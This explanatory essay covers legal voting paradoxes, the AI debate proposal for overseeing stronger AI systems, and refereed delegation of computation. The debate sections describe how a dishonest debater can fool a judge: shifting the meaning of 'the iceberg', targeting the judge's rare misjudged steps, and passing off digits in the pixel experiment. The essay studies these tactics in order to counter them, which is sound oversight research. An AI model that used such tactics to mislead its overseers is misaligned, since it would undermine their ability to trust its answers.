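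| Jackson, Black, Burton | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rutledge, Murphy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vinson, Douglas, Frankfurter, Reed | No | No | No |
| Total | 2 yes, 7 no | 3 yes, 6 no | 5 yes, 4 no |

The Court upheld the act by five votes to four, although seven justices rejected one ground for upholding it and six rejected the other. Each justice was consistent, and all nine could accept the rule that the act was valid if either ground was good. The act survived because the justices voted on the outcome. If they had voted on each ground separately and then applied that rule, they would have struck it down.

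A law professor recalls in *Wild voting paradox case in the 3rd Circuit*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, that he and his colleague Steven Salop named this the Tidewater Paradox, and that judges and scholars had paid it surprisingly little attention. It is more commonly called the doctrinal paradox, a name from Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993). It can also arise when a claim needs every element instead of any one ground. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) gives the example of a contract case before three judges, where the defendant is liable only if there was a contract and he broke it.

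| | Was there a contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant is liable if the judges vote on each issue separately, but not if they vote on the outcome. A different pair of judges supports each element, and only Judge X supports both. The conjunction problem in the Bendectin section came from one juror's doubts about two elements, whereas this paradox can arise even when every judge is completely certain. It requires at least two issues, so it cannot arise when a court decides a single question under section 1292(b).

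If judges were only expressing preferences, neither method of counting their votes would be more correct. Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 article contrasts children voting between a film and miniature golf with racing stewards voting on whether one jockey cut off another. The children's votes matter because they express what the children want, while the stewards' votes matter as evidence of what happened on the track. Kornhauser and Sager think judging is mostly like the stewards' vote. If so, it makes sense to ask which method is more often right.

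Suppose each of three judges decides each question in the contract case correctly 70 percent of the time, with independent errors. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the court reaches the right verdict.

| What really happened | Voting by issue | Voting by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| There was a contract and he broke it | 61 | 49 |
| There was a contract and he kept it | 83 | 89 |
| There was no contract and nothing to break | 95 | 98 |

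Compared with voting by outcome, voting by issue catches more defendants who are liable but also wrongly holds more defendants liable. The choice therefore depends partly on how many defendants are liable and on which mistake is worse. This fits Kornhauser and Sager's 1993 conclusion that neither method is always better. They proposed that judges who notice the paradox should discuss it and take a "metavote" on which method to use, considering whether the outcome or the reasons matter more, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences are. But by then every judge can see which method produces the result she prefers.

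A single justice can also switch methods without any metavote. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), five justices thought that a fellow prisoner, a paid FBI informant, had coerced a murder suspect into confessing. Justice Kennedy disagreed, so in his view the conviction should have stood. But he accepted the majority's answer and went on to the next issue, whether the confession had affected the verdict. He thought it had, and his vote gave the defendant a new trial by five to four. If Kennedy had voted on the outcome, as the justices did in *Tidewater*, the conviction would have stood by the same margin.

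Voting by outcome also gives later courts little guidance. A week after *Tidewater*, the Supreme Court sent another case back to a court of appeals for reconsideration "in the light of" that decision. The lower court could follow the result and let a citizen of the District sue, but it could not tell from the votes why the act was valid, because a majority of the justices had rejected each reason for upholding it.

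## The original AI debate proposal and its complexity-theoretic claims

Irving and colleagues designed AI debate for a judge who cannot follow some of the reasoning that the debaters can, so extra time might not help her. In court, by contrast, with unlimited time a jury could try every issue in a case and an appeals panel could read every exhibit.

The debate game starts with a question, such as whether to interview a job applicant. Two AI agents each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge picks the agent that said the most useful true thing, and one agent's win is the other's loss. Developers would train a model by having it play this game against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go. After training, they could use the model's opening answer without running the debate.

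The agents in AI debate choose their own answers and may both give the same one, whereas lawyers have to argue for their clients. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, which may hold for some kinds of question and fail for others.

### One line of argument

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them gives up because it has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge does not end the debate when she feels sure, because she might have felt sure of Bali before she heard about the passport, and of Alaska before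 she heard about the faster service.

Neither agent lists everything relevant, such as the beaches or the temperature in February. If Alice answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. A common-law pleader similarly lost if he departed from his earlier ground.

The possible courses of a debate form a tree. With ten possible replies at each turn, a debate of six statements can go a million ways. The reason an answer is right may involve the whole tree, but the judge hears only one path. That can be enough if both agents play well, because Bob attacks where he thinks Alice is weakest. If she can meet his best objection, she could probably have met the others. Similarly, a beginner who cannot assess a professional's opening move in Go can still count the score at the end of the game.

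The judge's inference is reliable only if Bob chooses well. Z, in the pleading example, may have lost his bond case by choosing the wrong one of four defences. A perfect player would always choose a winning defence if it had one, so being limited to one answer would not disadvantage it.

A single path works less well when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, because refuting one doesn't refute the others. Irving and colleagues suggest that agents could state their confidence in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the agent had overstated its confidence in it.

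### Perfect play and PSPACE

To see how far debate could reach in principle, Irving and colleagues assumed a polynomial-time judge, perfect play and debaters with unlimited computing power.

A polynomial-time judge can settle questions in P by herself and questions in NP with evidence from one debater. A second debater lets her settle questions of the form "is there a statement by Alice that wins whatever Bob replies?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "whatever" to the question. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, she can settle any question in PSPACE.

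A small formula illustrates the proof. Each letter stands for true or false.

*There exists x such that for all y there exists z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).*

Alice says the formula is true, so she chooses the values that follow "there exists". Bob says it is false, so he chooses the value that follows "for all". They choose in the order of the letters, and the judge then checks whether all three brackets hold.

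| Alice's x | Bob's y | Alice's best z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | Alice wins |
| True | False | True | Alice wins |
| False | True | False | Alice wins |
| False | False | Either | Bob wins, because (x or y) fails |

Alice wins by making x true and then setting z to the opposite of Bob's y. If she had to choose z before Bob chose y, he could copy her value and win, so the reordered formula is false.

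When a formula like this is true, Alice can win however Bob plays, since that is what "there exists" and "for all" mean, and when it is false, Bob can win however Alice plays. So if both play perfectly, the judge can tell from who wins whether the formula is true. She could try all eight combinations herself if there were three letters, but with 300 letters the number of combinations has 91 digits. Even then, she only has to put in the 300 values the debaters chose and evaluate the formula once.

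A standard theorem completes the proof by showing that a program can quickly turn any PSPACE question into a formula of this kind. The bookkeepers' halving shows why this is possible. A program with little memory can still run for perhaps 2^100 steps. Alice claims that it ends with "yes" and states what its memory contains halfway through, and her choice of memory state corresponds to "there exists". Bob picks the half he disputes, and his choice corresponds to "for all". After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The judge must also be able to read the memory states Alice describes, so the memory must be of polynomial size.

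This kind of debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, points out that a program could find the winner by trying every possible debate in turn, using only about as much memory as one transcript takes up.

The mathematics behind AI debate is older than the proposal itself. Li and colleagues trace the idea of all-powerful provers who convince a polynomial-time verifier to 1981 work by Chandra and others. Irving and colleagues later suggested that developers could train AI systems this way.

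Irving, Christiano and Amodei also warned that the complexity arguments "are analogies only", and did not expect any practical system to solve every problem in PSPACE. They argued that, at least in theory, a weak supervisor need not limit what a strong system can do.

Readers disagreed about the value of such results in the comments on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a post that ranks several ways of supervising AI by what they could achieve under perfect play. One argued that no physical machine can solve problems outside P. If so, nobody can build a perfect player, and a proof about perfect players does not show that real ones are safe. Another replied that they trusted a training method more if somebody had proved that it worked under ideal conditions. The first reader is right that the proof does not show real players are safe, but it is still useful for ruling out designs,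 because better training cannot fix a game that a liar wins under perfect play.

The second reader also doubted that P is a good model of a human judge. Complexity classes describe how fast a problem gets harder as it grows, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve a tiny instance of a very hard problem but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication is in P.

The halving argument also fails for processes that involve chance, as Irving and colleagues point out. Suppose Alice has to simulate 1,000 fair coin tosses and reports 1,000 heads. Bob cannot point to a wrong step, because heads is an acceptable result for any one toss, yet the whole sequence is extremely unlikely. Fixing the random choices in advance would restore the theorem, but Irving and colleagues doubted that real systems could learn to play the resulting game.

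### Debating with four or six pixels

The experiment in the 2018 paper used images and a small neural network as the judge, with no language or human judges. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the judge saw only four or six pixels of each one. The researchers trained the judge on pixels chosen at random from the inked parts of the digits.

Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing inked pixels to the judge. They chose which pixels to show but could not misreport them. Both were search programs that tried thousands of continuations of the debate before each move. The table gives the percentage of images on which the judge reached the right answer.

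| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar names no digit in advance | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

Making the liar commit to one false digit accounts for much of the gain. In the last column, the honest debater had to beat all nine false digits, but each in a separate game, so it could choose pixels that counted against that digit. In the middle column, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, so the honest debater had to rule out all nine with the same few pixels.

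The liar succeeded most often with 8s and 9s, for instance by passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the debaters could reveal only inked pixels. The honest debater could not show the judge a blank space where an 8 would have ink.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The debaters' advantage was that they saw more than the judge, which is easier to arrange than an advantage in reasoning. They could also consult the judge's network while planning their moves.

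Debates that only reveal facts are also much weaker than those in the PSPACE theorem. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed a game in which debaters can only reveal true features of the world, one at a time. If the answer depends on no more features than each debater has turns, the truth wins, because an honest debater can reveal them all. With fewer turns, the judge's error can be large. In the ledger example, the judge needed only one receipt because Ruth and Owen could also make claims about many entries at once.

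Irving and colleagues had people informally play a debate game with photographs of cats and dogs. Each debater could talk freely but reveal only one pixel. An honest debater might say that a small rectangle contained the cat's green eye. The liar would say the green was a blade of grass, and the honest debater would reply that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. One pixel was enough because a debater who thought a claim about a pixel was false could reveal that pixel and win, so leaving the claim unchallenged amounted to conceding it. The researchers found it extremely hard to lie in this game, but they did not test it formally.

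### Cross-examination and NEXP

Lying was easier when Barnes and colleagues had people debate physics puzzles. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. When the honest debater attacked one step, the dishonest debater could choose the meaning that protected that step, even if it made another step false. With so few words available, the honest debater struggled to explain the trick to the judge.

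To fix this, Barnes and colleagues let a debater question a copy of its opponent taken from when the opponent made the claim. The copy has to explain what "the iceberg" means without seeing the later messages, so it can't choose the meaning to suit them. If it says the ice alone, the honest debater can object that the total displacement need not rise. If it says the ice and the air, the debater can object that the air escapes rather than sinking. They called this cross-examination, although a witness in court remembers the earlier questions. Developers can rerun a language model without the later messages.

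In theory, copies extend debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE. NEXP is the class of questions for which a program can check a "yes" in exponential time, given the right evidence, which may be exponentially long.

For example, suppose a conference has 2^100 numbered sessions, and a short program can check whether a given pair shares a speaker. Alice claims that all the sessions fit into three time slots without any speaker having two sessions at once. Her timetable is too long to write down. If the judge asks her about one session after another, Alice can invent each answer to fit her earlier ones.

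Using copies of Alice prevents this. The judge asks one copy for the slot of one session and a second copy for the slot of another, and neither copy knows what the other was asked. If the copies always give the same slot for the same session, Alice has in effect committed to a complete timetable. If every possible timetable has a clash, hers does too. Bob has unlimited computing power and knows how the copies will answer, so he can find and name two clashing sessions. The judge then needs only two answers and one run of the short program. If the copies answer inconsistently, Bob can repeat a question until they contradict each other.

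*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) credits Barnes and Christiano with the NEXP result. The result does not show that training would produce the play it assumes. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides used, at least one side would want to switch. Each debater would want its copies to agree with one another but stay unpredictable to the opponent, which is another copy of the same model.

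The 2023 paper also let the judge read only selected parts of the transcript. This allows a simpler procedure in which one debater writes out its whole reasoning, the other points to a single step, and the judge checks only that step. Theorists now also call this procedure cross-examination, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a version of it. Like the copies, the written reasoning fixes Alice's answers before Bob chooses where to attack. From here on, cross-examination means this written version.

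### How many bits the judge must read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge can read and still decide correctly. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits the judge must read so that the honest debater can always win. Each query reads one bit of either the input that the question is about or the debate transcript, and the judge can choose it based on the bits she has already read. The measure does not count how much the debaters write.

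Their first bound uses circuits, which are networks of gates that each take two bits and return one. An "and" gate returns 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an "or" gate returns 1 if at least one is. The depth of a circuit is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the final output.

Take the circuit *(a or b) and (c or d)*, where *a* is 1 and the other three inputs are 0. Alice correctly says the output is 0, and Bob says it is 1. An "and" gate returns 0 only if one of its inputs is 0, so Alice has to point to such an input, and she picks *(c or d)*. Bob has to show that this gate returns 1, so he must point to *c* or *d*. The judge looks at the one he picks, finds 0 and rules for Alice. The judge has read three bits: Alice's choice, Bob's choice and one input. If Alice had picked *(a or b)*, Bob would have pointed to *a* and won.

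In general, the judge reads at most one bit more than the circuit's depth. A circuit 20 gates deep can have more than a million inputs, and the judge reads at most 21 bits. But a circuit with a million gates might be 1,000 gates deep, and then the bound is 1,001 bits.

Cross-examination gives a much better bound for deep circuits. Suppose the circuit has 2^20 (1,048,576) gates, and Alice again claims that the output is 0. She writes down the value of every gate. Bob then names one gate whose value he says does not follow from its two inputs.

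| What the judge reads | Bits |
|---|---|
| The number of the gate that Bob names | 20 |
| The value Alice wrote for that gate | 1 |
| The values of the gate's two inputs | 2 |
| Total | 23 |

If Alice is right, she can write the true values, and Bob has no faulty gate to name. If the output is really 1 and she has written 0, at least one of her values is wrong, and Bob can find the first wrong one by checking the gates in the order the circuit computes them. The inputs to that gate are right because they came earlier, so the wrong value cannot follow from them. If Alice writes 1 for the final gate, Bob names that gate and wins at once.

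The bound for any circuit is therefore log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit to the bound. The bookkeepers' judge needed ten rounds because Ruth and Owen gave their subtotals only when she asked. Here Alice writes out more than a million values, so Bob can go straight to the error.

If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge cannot read much less than this. The first bit she reads is fixed. The second can be either of two, depending on the first bit's value, and the third can be any of four. If she reads *k* bits, there are at most 2^*k* − 1 positions she might look at. If one of the *n* input bits is not among them, changing it does not change her verdict in any possible debate, even when it changes the right answer. So 2^*k* − 1 must be at least *n*, which means she must read more than log *n* bits.

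For example, suppose the question is whether a string of 2^20 bits contains an odd number of 1s. The judge must read at least 21 bits. Reading 23 is enough, because the question can be answered by a circuit with just under 2^20 gates, each of which outputs whether its two inputs differ. Letting the judge choose bits at random and err up to a third of the time would hardly help, since she would still have to read at least log *n* − 3 bits, which is 17 here.

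The main theorem covers a much larger set of problems, PSPACE/poly. This is PSPACE except that the program also receives extra information of polynomial length, which can depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that these are exactly the problems the judge can decide by reading O(log *n*) bits, meaning at most some fixed multiple of log *n*.

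The proof that so few bits are enough starts with the 2018 debate. The judge in that debate is a polynomial-time program, so a polynomial-size circuit can compute the same verdict. After the debate, Alice writes out the value of every gate in that circuit. Bob names the gate he disputes, and the new judge checks only that gate.

The converse holds because, by the earlier count, a judge who reads only a constant multiple of log *n* bits has a polynomial number of places she might look. The debaters can leave out any round she would never read, and a table of polynomial length can record where she looks after each answer. With that table as the hint, the problem is in PSPACE/poly.

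Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. Their theorem does not support so low a figure in general, because it limits queries to a constant times the logarithm of the input length, and the constant can differ between problems. If the original judge's circuit has *n*³ gates, the judge must read 63 bits for an input of that size. That is still very few, but 20 is close to the minimum for any question that depends on the whole input.

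It would be hard to show that an ordinary problem needs many more bits than the minimum. A proof that a problem in P needs at least log *n* + 6 bits would imply that every circuit for the problem has at least 8*n* gates. The best lower bound so far for such problems is about 5*n*, and progress in this field is rare, so the proof would be a breakthrough.

### Why bits are not hours

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. An ordinary computer could play either side in the debate over a million-gate circuit, but a perfect player for a 300-letter formula might have to search at least 10^90 combinations. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this assumption too strong, and its protocol for weaker debaters leaves out counterarguments. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, lists restoring counterarguments and cross-examination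 as an open problem.

Someone also has to store a transcript that may be far longer than the judge could read, and nobody may change it after Bob has seen it. The method for PSPACE/poly further requires Alice to write out the judge's own computation gate by gate, which is possible if the judge is a known program but not if the judge is a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters cannot use.

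The theorems also assume that the judge never makes a mistake. High average accuracy would not be enough, because a debater chooses which step she checks. Suppose she misjudges only one kind of step, which makes up one step in 100,000. A record of 2^20 steps would contain about ten of them. A dishonest Bob who knows her weakness can point to one of those and win, even though Alice has made no errors.

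Irving and colleagues had a similar worry about people. They imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which the debaters narrow their dispute to one inference. The debaters agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree about whether the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that it must be unique, because the conclusion follows from the form of the argument. But Irving and colleagues were unsure whether people can do this reliably, or whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

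Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that the human effort of judging grows only with log *n*. This holds if each bit takes about the same effort regardless of problem size, as when every bit is the value of a gate. It is much less likely to hold when the bits are human judgments. In an example from the 2023 paper, an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out a study because of a supposed flaw in the methods and estimates that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If the other debater objects, human raters answer yes or no, and the judge compares their answers with the estimate. Each answer is only one bit, but a rater may need to spend an afternoon on the study before giving it.

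## Disputes over computer calculations settled by checking one step

A dispute about a computer calculation can end in a step that can be checked without human judgment, and engineers have built working systems that do this. Suppose a client with a small computer pays a cloud company to run a long program. The company could save money by skipping part of the work and returning a plausible result. The client could ask for a cryptographic proof that the company ran the program correctly, but *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that producing one costs at least 10,000 times as much as running the program.

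Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, proposed that a client hire two or more companies to run the same program. If their results match, she accepts the result. If they differ, she acts as referee and works out who is wrong with very little computing of her own. She gets the right result as long as one company is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a journal article, gives the method its usual name and describes a prototype that handled ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers.

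### Forty rounds and one step

The method relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, typically 32 bytes long. Nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data with the same hash. To fingerprint a computer's whole memory, a program hashes each word (a small unit of memory), then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. This last hash is the root of a structure called a hash tree. A party that has given the root cannot later change its account of the memory without being caught. The party can prove what a single word contained by supplying one hash from each level of the tree below the root. For a memory of 2^30 words, that takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

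Nehab and Teixeira (2022) describe how such a dispute proceeds in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*. Suppose the program runs for 2^40 steps, or about 1.1 trillion. Companies A and B agree on the machine's state at the start, meaning everything in its memory and registers, but they give different roots for its state at the end. The referee finds where they diverged by repeatedly halving the disputed stretch, as the judge did with the bookkeepers' ledger, but she compares the two companies' roots at the midpoint instead of subtotals. About a billion steps remain in dispute after 10 rounds, about a million after 20 and about a thousand after 30. After 40 rounds, one step is left, and A and B agree on the state before it but disagree on the state after it.

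The referee asks A for the few words of memory that this step reads or changes, with the hashes that prove them. She checks these against the root both companies accepted, runs the step, and calculates the new root. A wins if it matches the root A gave and loses otherwise. If the step reads or changes three words, the proofs take less than three kilobytes. Each company has also sent 40 hashes during the search.

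An honest company always wins. It gives the true root in every round, so any state both companies accept is true. The disputed stretch therefore always starts from a true state and ends at one that only the honest company has reported correctly. Whatever hashes its opponent invents along the way, the opponent will be wrong about the last step left in dispute. Cross-examination would take fewer rounds, but here it would require sending about 35 terabytes of hashes, so the referee asks only for the ones she needs.

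The final step can also be a check of signatures instead of a machine instruction. *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (Agrawal, Neu and colleagues, 2022) describes a digital wallet that uses the same search for Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public record of transactions). The wallet has to know which committee can currently sign the record, and each committee signs a message that hands over to the next. If two servers report different sequences of committees, the wallet finds the first committee on which they differ and checks the signatures on that handover. For a ten-year-old record, the wallet started nine times faster than the best existing design and downloaded 180 times less data.

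### Many false claims and silent opponents

Every computer that maintains Ethereum repeats every calculation made on it, so calculation there is slow and expensive. Systems called optimistic rollups run the calculation elsewhere and post only the result. The result becomes final unless somebody challenges it within a set time, usually a week. A program on the blockchain referees any dispute. The result can decide who owns a great deal of money, and an attacker can open thousands of accounts and post a different false result from each.

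Canetti and his co-authors suggested two ways to handle more than two parties. The referee could eliminate one liar at a time, which might take years, or the honest party could dispute every liar's claim at once, which might need more computing power than it has. Matching the false claims against one another seems better, but an attacker could then post the correct result himself, defend it badly on purpose and have it thrown out.

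Nehab and Teixeira prevented this by requiring a stronger commitment at the start. Each claim must include the root of a second hash tree, built from the machine's state at every point in the calculation. Each later answer needs a proof that it belongs to that tree, so nobody can defend a correct claim with false answers, and any honest person can take over its defence. The claims are then paired off in a knockout tournament. With 1,023 false claims and one true one, the honest side has to win ten matches instead of 1,023.

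An attacker can also stop answering. A short deadline is unsafe because designers assume that an attacker might be able to block other people's messages to the blockchain for up to a week in total, and the referee cannot distinguish a silent liar from an honest party whose messages are blocked. Rollups therefore often use a chess clock, which gives each side a fixed total time for all its moves. In a tournament, however, the attacker can use up about a week in every round.

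*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) spreads that week over the whole dispute. With its recommended settings, each round lasts 18 hours, and the referee puts the claims into groups of four, in which each claim plays the other three at the same time. A claim that fails to win its group gets a mark, and 21 marks eliminate it. The attacker has to block a well-defended claim's defenders for at least 8 hours to make it miss its deadline, so doing this 21 times would use up the entire week. The referee also groups claims with similar numbers of marks, because otherwise the attacker could keep half of his claims free of marks by having the other half lose to them.

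Posting a claim in Dave requires a deposit of 3 ether, Ethereum's currency. An attacker who posts a million false claims loses 3 million ether. The honest side needs 3 ether for its own deposit and about 7 for fees, and gets both back at the end. Nehab and colleagues compare Dave with the earlier tournament and with BoLD, a system in which the honest side fights all the false claims in parallel. The table shows what the honest side would need in each system to withstand an attack costing 3 million ether.

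| System | Deposit (ether) | Expenses (ether) | Delay (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Earlier tournament, one search level | 1 | 1 | 22 |
| BoLD, one search level | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 |
| BoLD, three search levels | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 |

The one-level versions of the older systems are hypothetical. Both systems record the machine's state only at intervals, because hashing the memory after every instruction takes far longer than running the instruction itself. They therefore need further levels of search to cover the instructions in between. Dave avoids the extra levels by treating a long run of instructions as a single step. The referee checks a cryptographic proof of that step instead of running it, which is practical because the proof covers only a small part of the calculation.

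Dave's own designers made this comparison, and it shows a trade-off more than a clear winner. BoLD finishes in a week if the honest side can raise enough money, while Dave takes longer but lets almost anyone defend the truth. The five-week figure also assumes that the attacker blocks nobody. If the attacker uses the full week of blocking, a dispute with a million false claims takes about 50 days, according to the paper's figures.

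Bitcoin is less suited to settling these disputes than Ethereum because its scripts can do only simple arithmetic and cannot carry data from one transaction to the next. In *BitVMX* (Lerner, Amela and colleagues, 2024), the operator who posted the result publishes hashes in each round, and a challenger picks the part of the calculation where the error lies. Splitting the calculation into more parts per round reduces the number of rounds but requires the operator to publish more hashes. A program of 2^32 steps takes 32 rounds and 32 hashes with two parts, 16 rounds and 48 hashes with four, and 8 rounds and 120 hashes with sixteen.

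Before they start, the two sides lock up deposits and sign the transactions that the dispute might need. If the operator misses a deadline, the challenger can use one of these transactions to take the money. When the search ends, the challenger says what is wrong with the disputed step, such as a value the operator misread from memory, and Bitcoin runs at most one instruction to check. Lerner and colleagues describe the case of a single challenger and leave the size of the deposits and the rewards for challengers to later work.

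### Training runs and rounding errors

Verde, the system that Arun and colleagues designed, applies refereed delegation to machine learning. Training a neural network means repeating one kind of step many times, slightly adjusting the model's numbers each time. When two companies return different models, the referee first finds the earliest training step on which they differ. Within that step, she finds the first operation with a disputed result, such as the multiplication of two matrices, and runs it herself. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

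The companies have to save copies of the model during training so that they can answer questions in a dispute. Saving more copies takes more storage but leaves less to rerun. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 20 copies take a few hundred gigabytes, and a dispute requires rerunning about 5 percent of the training. With 100 copies, storage rises to a few terabytes and the rerun falls to about 1 percent.

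Rounding causes a harder problem. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation in machine learning, split long sums into parts, and different models of GPU split them differently, so two honest companies can get slightly different results. Their hashes would not match, and the referee would find a dispute even though nobody had cheated.

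Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that makes every GPU add numbers in the same order. When multiplying matrices, the GPU can still calculate different entries at the same time, but it adds the terms of each entry one after another. The library also keeps the random choices made in training the same from run to run, the remedy that Irving and colleagues doubted would work for debate. The table shows how much longer some tasks took with RepOps than with standard software.

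| Model | GPU | Extra time to run (%) | Extra time to train (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84 | 312 |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4, 16 GB | 218 | 374 |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58 | 67 |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98 | 126 (fine-tuning only) |

The client also pays for the work at least twice, since two companies do it. The total is still below ten times the cost of one ordinary run, far cheaper than a cryptographic proof. A bigger obstacle is that RepOps works only when each company uses one GPU and 32-bit numbers. Developers train large models on many GPUs, often with less precise numbers, and Arun and colleagues left that case for later.

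In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) accept small differences in results instead of eliminating them. They ran models on several kinds of GPU and measured how much the results of each operation normally vary. A challenger can start a dispute only if a result falls outside this range, and the search ends at the first operation whose result does. The referee then checks whether the difference in that operation's result exceeds the largest rounding error mathematically possible, or asks a committee to vote on whether it falls within the measured range. With this method, running an 8-billion-parameter model took only 0.3 percent longer.

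A cheat can exploit a tolerance by adding errors small enough to pass. Yao and colleagues tried to change models' answers this way. Up to 2.4 percent of their attacks succeeded against the mathematical limit on one language model, and none succeeded against the measured range, which is usually 100 to 1,000 times narrower. But checking the measured range requires most of the committee to be honest, a stronger assumption than one honest party. The designers also tested only attacks they had thought of, so a cleverer one might still work.

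Both systems check only that a company ran the right model correctly. If the model gives a wrong answer to a medical question, two honest companies will return the same wrong answer, so no dispute will arise.

### Choosing between two models with one experiment

Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, study how to tell which of two models is more accurate. Suppose a biologist has two models that predict how proteins interact. She can see their predictions but not how they work, and checking a prediction requires an expensive laboratory experiment. Two provers, each with more computing power or knowledge than she has, offer to help. At least one is honest, but she doesn't know which. A query here means looking up one value herself, either by running an experiment or by getting a prediction from a model.

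She could pick 10,000 proteins at random, which is roughly enough to measure an error rate to within one percentage point. She asks both provers for each model's prediction and the true answer for every protein. If the provers disagree about any value, she checks one disputed value herself and trusts whichever prover was right about it on all the others, so she makes one query instead of thousands. One lie is enough to identify the dishonest prover because an honest prover never reports a false value.

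Random samples are less useful when both models are very good. If the models disagree on only one protein in a billion, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly include none of the proteins they disagree on. Canetti and colleagues devised a procedure in which the provers help the biologist randomly sample only proteins on which the models disagree, and she can detect a prover that tries to bias the selection. She then chooses the model that is right more often on those samples.

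With high probability, her choice has an error rate at most 1 + ε times that of the better model, where ε can be as small as she likes. If ε is 0.1 and the better model is wrong twice in a million cases, her choice is wrong at most 2.2 times in a million. The number of samples grows with 1 + 1/ε², which is 101 for this ε, but she still makes only one query. With a single prover, she would have to check the truth for almost every possible input. The factor of 1 + ε applies when each prediction is either right or wrong and every input is equally likely. For other measures of error and other distributions of inputs, the factor is 3 + ε.

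The precise version saves the biologist work but can require an enormous amount from the provers. If they know nothing about the models in advance, they may have to try every possible input, and the number of inputs doubles with each additional bit. Canetti and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no general method can avoid this, even if everyone can read the models' code. The version with 10,000 random proteins doesn't require this extra work and looks more practical. Canetti and colleagues also suggest that the guarantees often still hold when both provers merely want to win, but they only point to blockchains and AI debate as support and do not prove it.

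### Why arguments are harder to search

Refereed delegation and debate both need at least one party to tell the truth. If every company in Verde lies, the referee still accepts one of their results. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, replace this assumption with financial incentives. Their client pays two companies a modest fee if their answers match. If the answers differ, she finds the honest one and pays it a much larger reward. Two companies that agree to make up the same answer would then each gain by secretly computing and reporting the correct one. The scheme fails if they can make a binding agreement to share the reward.

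The referee also has to be able to carry out the final step. This is possible in some arguments, such as when the last question is whether a quotation appears in a document. But if two AI systems argue about whether a higher minimum wage led to job losses in a town, they might narrow the dispute to whether a neighbouring town is similar enough for a fair comparison. The referee cannot settle that by following an instruction.

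The parties to a dispute over a calculation agree in advance on the starting state and the complete set of rules. Debaters can agree on a body of evidence, as lawyers stipulate facts, but they have no complete list of permitted inferences. Their words can also change meaning between steps, as "the iceberg" did in the physics debate, whereas a hash fixes every bit of a machine's state.

A calculation must also be deterministic, meaning that the same start and rules always give the same result, so that two different results prove somebody made an error. Two honest economists, by contrast, can study the same wage figures and reach different conclusions, and the first point on which they differ may be a matter of judgment where both are reasonable. Yao and colleagues could measure how much results differ between GPUs that run the same calculation correctly, but it is hard to see how anyone would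 set a similar tolerance for differences in economists' judgment.

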